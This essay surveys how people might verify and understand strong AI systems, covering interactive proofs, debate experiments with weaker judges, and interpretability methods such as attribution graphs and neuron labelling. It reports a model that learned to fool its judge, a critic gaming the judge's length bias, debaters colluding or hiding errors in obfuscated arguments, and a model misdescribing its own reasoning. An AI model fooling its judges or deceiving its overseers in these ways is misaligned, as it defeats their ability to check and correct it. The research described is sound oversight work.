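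Readable proofs can also be wrong, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil at Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

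Their definition also seems to exclude results that mathematicians have accepted for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer check too long for anyone to do by hand, and later versions are simpler but still need a computer. Most mathematicians call this a theorem with an unsatisfying proof. The same description fits the Riemann hypothesis, and it leaves open the possibility that the proof will become more satisfying.

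De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what mathematicians want. A verified theorem is enough for someone who only needs the result. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime that was guaranteed to be reliable only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Programmers can now rely on Miller's test without knowing what a theta lift is, but a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem by the same method needs to know.

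Alpöge's theorems don't cover Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the zeta function in larger number systems. On 29 November, Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately released preprints that extend the result to two important families of these functions. According to Liu, both preprints use the same determinant strategy but reach the result in substantially different ways.

Adapting an argument to new cases is normally a sign of understanding, but it is less reliable when AI systems help, because no person may fully grasp the new proof either. The same is true of shorter proofs and written guides. The talk that Tao asks for is a harder test to pass without understanding, at least if the speaker has to answer the audience's questions alone.

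## Weaker judges assessing stronger systems

Good questions can expose a bad argument even when the person asking knows far less than the person answering. Computer scientists have studied an extreme case where one party has unlimited computing power but can't be trusted, and the other has little computing power but can ask questions. They proved that the weak party can verify far more than it could work out alone. Experiments in which people and weaker AI models judge stronger models have had mixed results.

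### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing time but can ask random questions that the prover can't predict. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, but any prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

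Theorists call the class of problems that have such proofs IP. Another class, PSPACE, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (The memory may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length.) In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same:

IP = PSPACE

One problem in PSPACE is whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of a board. Trying every line of play on a large board would take longer than the age of the universe. Shamir's theorem implies that a prover with unlimited computing power could still convince a modest computer of the right answer, in an exchange whose length grows moderately with the size of the board.

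### The sum-check protocol

Shamir built on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had invented shortly before. The protocol lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes how Shamir applied the protocol repeatedly to logical formulas containing "for every" and "there exists", which can express questions such as who wins at Hex.

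A small example shows how it works. Take the polynomial

g = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃

where each variable is 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, and the prover claims that the values of g add up to 4. In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ open, writes it as X, and adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. The result is 2X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number, here 5, and puts it in place of x₁. The formula gives 11 at X = 5, so the prover now has to show that the remaining sum is 11.

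| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 11X | 0 + 11 = 11 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 + 3X | 15 + 18 = 33 | 2 | 21 |

After the third round, no variables are left. The verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) = 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21, which matches, and accepts the claim. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out that this is the only time the verifier has to evaluate g itself.

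Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 5. The correct formula, 2X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover would have to send a different one, such as 3X + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 16 instead of 11, so the prover has another false claim to defend. Unless a challenge falls on a point where the true and false lines meet, the prover's claim stays false until the last step, where the verifier detects the error by its own calculation.

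Real protocols calculate modulo a large prime, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime. The numbers then stay a manageable size, and the verifier can choose each challenge from an enormous range. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the limit on a cheating prover's chance of success:

chance of accepting a false sum ≤ n × d / p

Here n is the number of variables, d is the degree of the polynomial and p is the prime.

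With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ inputs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that evaluated g at a billion inputs per second would need 13 days. If g is a chain like the one above, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₄₉x₅₀, the verifier needs 50 rounds and roughly 300 additions and multiplications. With a 19-digit prime, the verifier accepts a false claim less than once in ten quadrillion attempts.

By the end the verifier is convinced but has learned almost nothing about why the sum is right. The sum in the small example is 4 because x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ each equal 1 for two of the eight inputs, those where both variables in the product are 1. Someone who sees this can work out the 50-variable sum in a minute, because each of the 49 products equals 1 for a quarter of the inputs. The prover's messages don't include this explanation or, unlike a proof in Lean, any complete argument that somebody could study later.

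### When the verifier is a person

The theorem assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake and a statement with a precise mathematical form. A claim such as "This bridge will be safe for ten years" has no such form, and people make mistakes even in easy checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a human verifier who can make mistakes. The person questions a language model, makes small checks, and accepts the claim only if enough of them pass. If the error rates of the checks are known, this procedure can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, however the language model answers.

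More checks catch more false claims, but they also reject more true ones by mistake. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Checking one requirement at random finds the violation one time in 20, so she needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If she also wrongly sees a violation in 1% of her checks, running 59 of them will make her reject about 45% of valid schedules.

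She would do better to go through all 20 requirements once, because a mistake in a schedule stays in one place and random checks can miss it. Random checks save so much work in the sum-check protocol because a single false value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so nearly any challenge reveals it.

Some practical tasks are easier to check than to do. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply the claimed product and the original pair of tables by the same random list of zeros and ones, then compare the results. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five checks with independent random lists at most about 3% of the time. For tables of 100 rows and columns, each check takes at most 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the full calculation. Zhang and colleagues find that, under assumed levels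 of mental effort, five checks can be reliable enough when direct multiplication with the same effort is not, but they have not tested this on people.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge claims that have no mathematical form. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which one is right. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

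In its strict form, debate resembles the sum-check protocol, because the judge has to settle only one small part of the argument. Suppose the engineer's AI system supports its advice with a million additions, and a second system disputes the total. The two systems must then disagree about the total of at least one half of the additions, and then about one half of that half. After 20 steps they disagree about a single addition, which she can do herself. Debate has dealt with the bandwidth gap for verification, because she didn't have to read the other 999,999 additions, but she still doesn't know what makes the bridge unsafe.

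Debate works only if the honest system can find the mistake in the dishonest system's argument. A dishonest system could present a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate, which theorists call an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a newer version of debate designed to reduce this risk. The two systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

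### Judges who could not see the text

Most experiments have used a looser kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange. The best-known is reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a language model had read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments, up to 150 words each over three rounds, with quotations that a program had checked against the text.

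For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, a setup called consultancy. A third group saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, the human judges did almost as well as people in earlier research who had read the stories and scored 89% on similar questions. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They made 65% of their judgements with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

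These are good results, but hiding a text creates a knowledge gap. A typical story had about 7,000 tokens, which takes a little over 20 minutes to read, and every earlier reader with enough time had answered the questions correctly. A judge who read the story would therefore probably have answered correctly without a debate. The experiment shows that two opposed advisers can pass on the important parts of a text to someone who hasn't read it. It gives little evidence about what would happen if the judge could read everything and still not follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information.

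Their judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments, which supports this reading. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that the quotations contributed more than the debating.

### Judges who could see everything

Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors also tried tasks in which no information was hidden from the judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the judges were all AI models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

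In the three collections with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did best when they could read the text themselves. In the text-only collections where nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse.

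The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though it had all the facts and a correct explanation. Often the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before deciding did no better, and often did worse.

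This result comes closer to showing an intelligence gap than anything in the hidden-text experiments, because neither more information nor more reasoning closed the gap. But nobody gave the judge the best possible explanation, and it may never have learned how to judge a debate. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so a difference in general ability didn't cause the failure.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a debate helps. In their version, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Across five pairs of stronger and weaker models, the second model's input raised the weaker model's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

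In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take the critic's word. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct decisions without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, we can't tell from five pairs whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the benefit of the critic's first statement.

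### How accuracy changes with the ability gap

The most direct attempt to relate a judge's success to the difference in ability is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different strengths debate and judge one another on 20 questions from each of four collections. As a measure of general ability they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Each model also received separate ratings as a debater and as a judge, which predict the outcome of a debate:

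chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

D is the debater's rating and J is the judge's.

On three of the four collections, models with greater general ability were right more often as judges (J rose) but were not noticeably better at misleading the judge as debaters (D stayed about the same). On the fourth, neither rating changed much.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well debate would work if the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability. With a gap that large, people on Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. Even with a chain of intermediate models, each judging one slightly stronger than itself, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed at random.

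The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation, although it is often quoted as a measurement. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and the estimate assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the data. Each line is also based on few questions. When a question had a source text, the debate judges couldn't see it, so part of the difficulty was again missing knowledge.

The general pattern seems more reliable than the exact number. As the difference in ability between judge and debaters grows, the judge's accuracy falls towards chance, apparently because the judge is too weak to benefit from the debate. This is less worrying than a decline caused by more persuasive debaters, since better judges would help. But it is not reassuring for human judges, because their abilities will not rise with those of the systems they assess.

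### Recent studies with human judges

A weak language model's failure as a judge may not predict a person's, because the two differ in many ways. Two recent studies tested people on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, judged 121 factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people answered questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. The debaters in this second study were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the GPT-4o in the COVID-19 study.

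In both studies people answered once before hearing the arguments and again afterwards.

| Study | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser assigned a side at random did not. The low starting figure in the second study was partly deliberate, because about half the participants held a false general belief about the subject. They still finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

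Carro and colleagues also ran something close to a test of understanding. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak because the result was not significantly better than chance.

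The comparison with a single adviser may also make debate look more effective than it is. In both studies, that adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which a real assistant would not normally do. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people with various kinds of extra assistance did no better overall than people who used open consultancy with a leading model. It also reports that no known published test had shown any method to beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern model. The debates about mirror life and COVID-19 don't provide such a test, because neither study included an open adviser.

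In all these studies, the questions were difficult mainly because people lacked the facts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task didn't involve long chains of reasoning. A study of the intelligence gap would need to test human judges on questions whose answers they couldn't follow even after careful teaching, and nobody seems to have done this.

### Persuasive but false arguments

One objection is that a more capable system may be better at sounding right than at being right. The COVID-19 study shows that a single persuasive adviser can talk people out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a person who had started with the correct one, and only 49.3% of these people still had the correct answer at the end. True arguments were more effective, but not overwhelmingly so. When the adviser was right and the person wrong, 74.7% changed to the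 correct answer.

Judges are misled less often when a second adviser argues the other side. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Khan and colleagues similarly found that AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. More skilled debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the right answer.

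The models in these experiments had been trained to be honest, among other things, so they may have argued for falsehoods less well than a deceptive system would. Debate also doesn't protect every judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, the small model Gemma-3-4B answered 72.3% of the questions correctly on its own but only 47.5% after reading debates.

Training puts more pressure on the judge, because the stronger system has many chances to learn what fools it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. They knew the true answers but did not use them in training. The model's accuracy soon began to fall while its rewards kept rising, so it was learning to fool the judge.

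The researchers then trained the model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to cheat sooner, but an extra round in which it answered the critic made up for this.

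In early runs, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but some valid objections take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, so the judge depends less on the critic.

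## Reading a model's internal workings

Judges in a debate can rely only on the models' words. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings as it runs, because their computers calculate every number it uses. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these workings. If people can make sense of the numbers, this research could give them an account of a decision that doesn't depend on the model being honest.

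### Activations, features and circuits

Suppose a model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". As it processes each word, each of its neurons (small units of calculation arranged in layers) produces a number called an activation. A list showing one neuron at 3.1 and the next at 0 means nothing to a reader.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something. If the same few neurons are active whenever the text is about Texas, and rarely otherwise, that pattern is a Texas feature. A circuit is a chain of features that together perform a task. For example, features for Dallas might activate features for Texas, which then combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". But the model might instead have memorised the answer. It would output "Austin" in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show which process produced it.

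### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for circuits like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Most researchers then thought that single neurons were hard to interpret because many have several unrelated functions. The team therefore trained a replacement for the neurons, made of 30 million features that together approximate what the neurons calculate. Few of these features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describes this "replacement model" in detail.

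To explain one answer, the researchers run the prompt through the replacement model and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the lines are their effects on each other. A program removes the points and lines that contribute little. A person then reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, names it, and groups features with related meanings. Because the replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, the graph also contains error nodes, which make up the difference but which nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention pattern without explaining attention, the part of a model that moves information between words.

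The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the expected path through Texas. It also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals instead. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real. The researchers had named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results.

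The method can also reveal procedures that the model describes wrongly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of adding 36 and 59. One path in the model approximates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. The procedure it actually uses is easy to understand once someone has found it.

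### Hours of work on a few words

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but checking it takes longer. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

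Each graph traces the causes of one output word. If studying each graph took a person one hour, a 300-word answer would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A model that writes 75 words a second would write the same answer in four seconds.

For the successful prompts, this is mostly a bandwidth gap. The finished Dallas diagram has a handful of labelled boxes, which a reader can take in within a minute. Nearly all the work went into compressing a huge graph into those boxes. Many of the features in a typical graph are also uninformative. In an addition problem, for instance, many represent little more than the fact that the text is about numbers. The team also found the raw graphs not particularly useful until they had built an interactive display for exploring them.

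The other three-quarters of prompts are harder to classify. For many of them, the tools may have failed to produce the information a person would need, for example because too much of the computation sat in error nodes or in the attention pattern. If so, the problem is that nobody has an explanation yet, not that people can't understand it. This is closest to a knowledge gap, except that nobody yet has the missing knowledge to teach.

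Better tools may not remove the length problem. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple prompts. Suzuki and Wang's theorem on explaining a whole model suggests something similar. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and a model may use a different circuit when a task is reworded.

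### Neurons that people can read

The replacement model adds error and expense, so it would help if researchers could read the neurons directly. In 2023 this looked hopeless. Researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of a small language model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

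Nick Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread much of the evidence for this. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

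Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things have a history that connects those things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron did two unrelated things.

Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. The comparison with 2023 is also rough, because the models, tools and standards have changed.

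Two other groups reached compatible results by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that circuits built directly from neurons need no more parts than circuits built from learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. The link is the name "John", which the neuron adds both times, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

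Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore understand each neuron, but would have many to read.

### Models that label neurons

AI systems can now do much of the labelling. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire used AI agents to experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write a short description of each. In one test of the descriptions, another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another, models could use them to write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

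Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. In the third and most demanding test, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

The 95% is weaker evidence than the 73%, because a description can do well against random text without being precise. "Texas" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Texas law, since few random passages mention Texas. The 73% comes from a harder test, predicting how active the neuron is at each word, but it also means that the description misses a good part of the neuron's behaviour.

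Descriptions like these already have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons chosen this way also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the job.

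A description may reflect only the texts that someone happened to try. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field's original aims included explaining surprising behaviour in new situations and anticipating problems in future models. A label that works on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

Labelling also doesn't reduce the number of neurons a person has to read about. Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer at each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons per token. Someone who read one label every five seconds would need almost 18 hours to read them all.

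*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons it needs rose about twentyfold. If individual neurons are as readable as Cammarata thinks, the remaining gap is one of bandwidth, and it grows with model size. AI agents can read all the labels, but people then have to rely on the agents' summaries.

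### Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders explain a model's activations in text that a person can read without any training. They consist of two language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train the two together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the text must contain much of the information in the original.

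In one test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with this tool did better than those without it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the translations showed the model registering that it was being evaluated. It also warns that the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer being read, so an auditor needs separate evidence before relying on one.

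A translation can also look informative without revealing anything. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that the translating model may just reconstruct the text the other model is reading. If the text mentions Dallas, a translation that mentions Texas proves little. One way to check is to use models that have learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Several of these models receive the same question, so the word can't be inferred from the question.

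Rebuilding an activation correctly doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text either. Two models that train together could in principle give an English word a meaning of their own, and the second model would still rebuild the activation. Experiments with invented words, described below, suggest this is a realistic concern.

### Olah's curve

So far the concepts in these examples have been familiar ones, such as Texas or a man called John. Chris Olah, one of the founders of this kind of interpretability, has a hypothesis about whether that will last. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that this is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

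Olah's curve plots how interpretable models are as they become more capable. The simplest models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are hard to read because, on Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that point the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", and people find them harder to understand again.

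There was little evidence in 2019. Olah's example of the rising part was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The gains since 2023 seem to fit this pattern, because much larger models also have neurons that researchers can interpret.

Cammarata's results complicate this picture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret at first, but at least 99% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could interpret them all. The smaller ones had coarser but not confused concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car. If these results hold generally, design affects clarity more than Olah's theory implies, and the messy part of the curve was partly due to how people built networks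 at the time.

There is less evidence about the falling part of the curve, which is the part that matters for systems far beyond human ability. Grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's ideas unnatural but partly learned them. Cammarata reports readable neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters, and models of that size now exceed most people at many tasks. This counts somewhat against an early fall. But the labels come from people, or from AI agents that use people's words. If a neuron represents something close to a human concept but not identical to it, it would probably be given that concept's label, and the label would probably pass a test against random text.

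Hubinger doubts that the curve has to fall. He suggests that the drop appears only because the reader is an unaided person, and that a person working with AI assistants might keep up. This may be right about checking a model, but the person may still not understand an alien concept if the assistants do the interpreting and pass on only a verdict.

### Shared representations

If capable models all develop the same concepts, what people learn from one model should help with the next. There is decent evidence for some convergence. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported in 2023 that the features its researchers found were largely the same in different small models. Features are also shared between languages within a single model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same core features for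 smallness and oppositeness each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that capable models are converging on a common picture of the world. They compared which items each model treats as similar, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

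Differences between models still affect how well one can explain another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained to describe features and activations. Llama-3.1-8B did better at describing itself than every other method tested, and models were generally better at explaining themselves than at explaining others. A larger Llama model could explain the smaller one much better when it started from a ready-made conversion between their activations instead of a random one, by a factor of 2.7 on ordinary activations. The models' internal states therefore seem to have much in common, but not enough for one model to read another without a conversion.

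None of this shows that models are converging on human concepts. Learning from human writing pulls them towards the distinctions people make, but they could also converge on concepts that no person has. Research on teaching models new words provides a clear example.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, others only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ. On this view, understanding a model is partly a communication problem, and people usually solve such problems by inventing words, such as "doomscrolling".

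They give three main reasons why new words would help. A useful word leaves out most of the detail but is still specific, whereas a complete circuit diagram is too detailed and a test score too vague. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" at once. Finally, a new word helps researchers avoid assuming too much. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive, and called it the sentiment neuron. If it had an invented name, people would be less likely to assume that it matches what they mean by sentiment.

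Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but they think relying on such descriptions would be as awkward as defining a house every time one wanted to mention it. On that account, a new word is a form of compression that helps only people who have already learned the concept.

They also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap automatically. They argue that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen it, since people by definition don't know how to do things beyond human ability. This step is weak, because people can often follow a solution they couldn't have found, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's moves. Their other argument is more convincing. Adding a single meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and people have no good explanation for this.

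### How a new word is trained and tested

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later tried this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word with its own embedding and kept the rest of the model fixed.

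To teach Gemma a new word for one-sentence answers, the researchers took 700 ordinary questions and added a request that used the word. They paired each question with one-sentence answers from a stronger model and with Gemma's usual long answers. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, making the short answers more likely and the long ones less likely by comparison. Gemma's answers went from about 43 sentences to about two when the request included the new word.

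The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma could often describe the word's effect, although nobody had given it a definition. For a word that caused wrong answers, its description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A description like this could be an invention, so the researchers tested it by putting it into the request in place of the new word. They measured how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

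share of the gap closed = (score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

The table compares the new word with the first synonym Gemma gave and with a long description that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

| What the word causes | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
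| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, except for the one for "like". Gemma's synonyms for that word included "solitary" and "lone". The researchers had started its training from the embedding of "single", so these synonyms probably reflect that starting point more than anything the model learned.

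Other synonyms worked although no person would have chosen them. When asked for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". The researchers then asked it ordinary questions and requested "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model that had no exposure to the new word, also responded to "lack", and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The two models share a use of "lack" that people don't, but they come from the same company and may have had related training, so we can't tell how widely the word would work.

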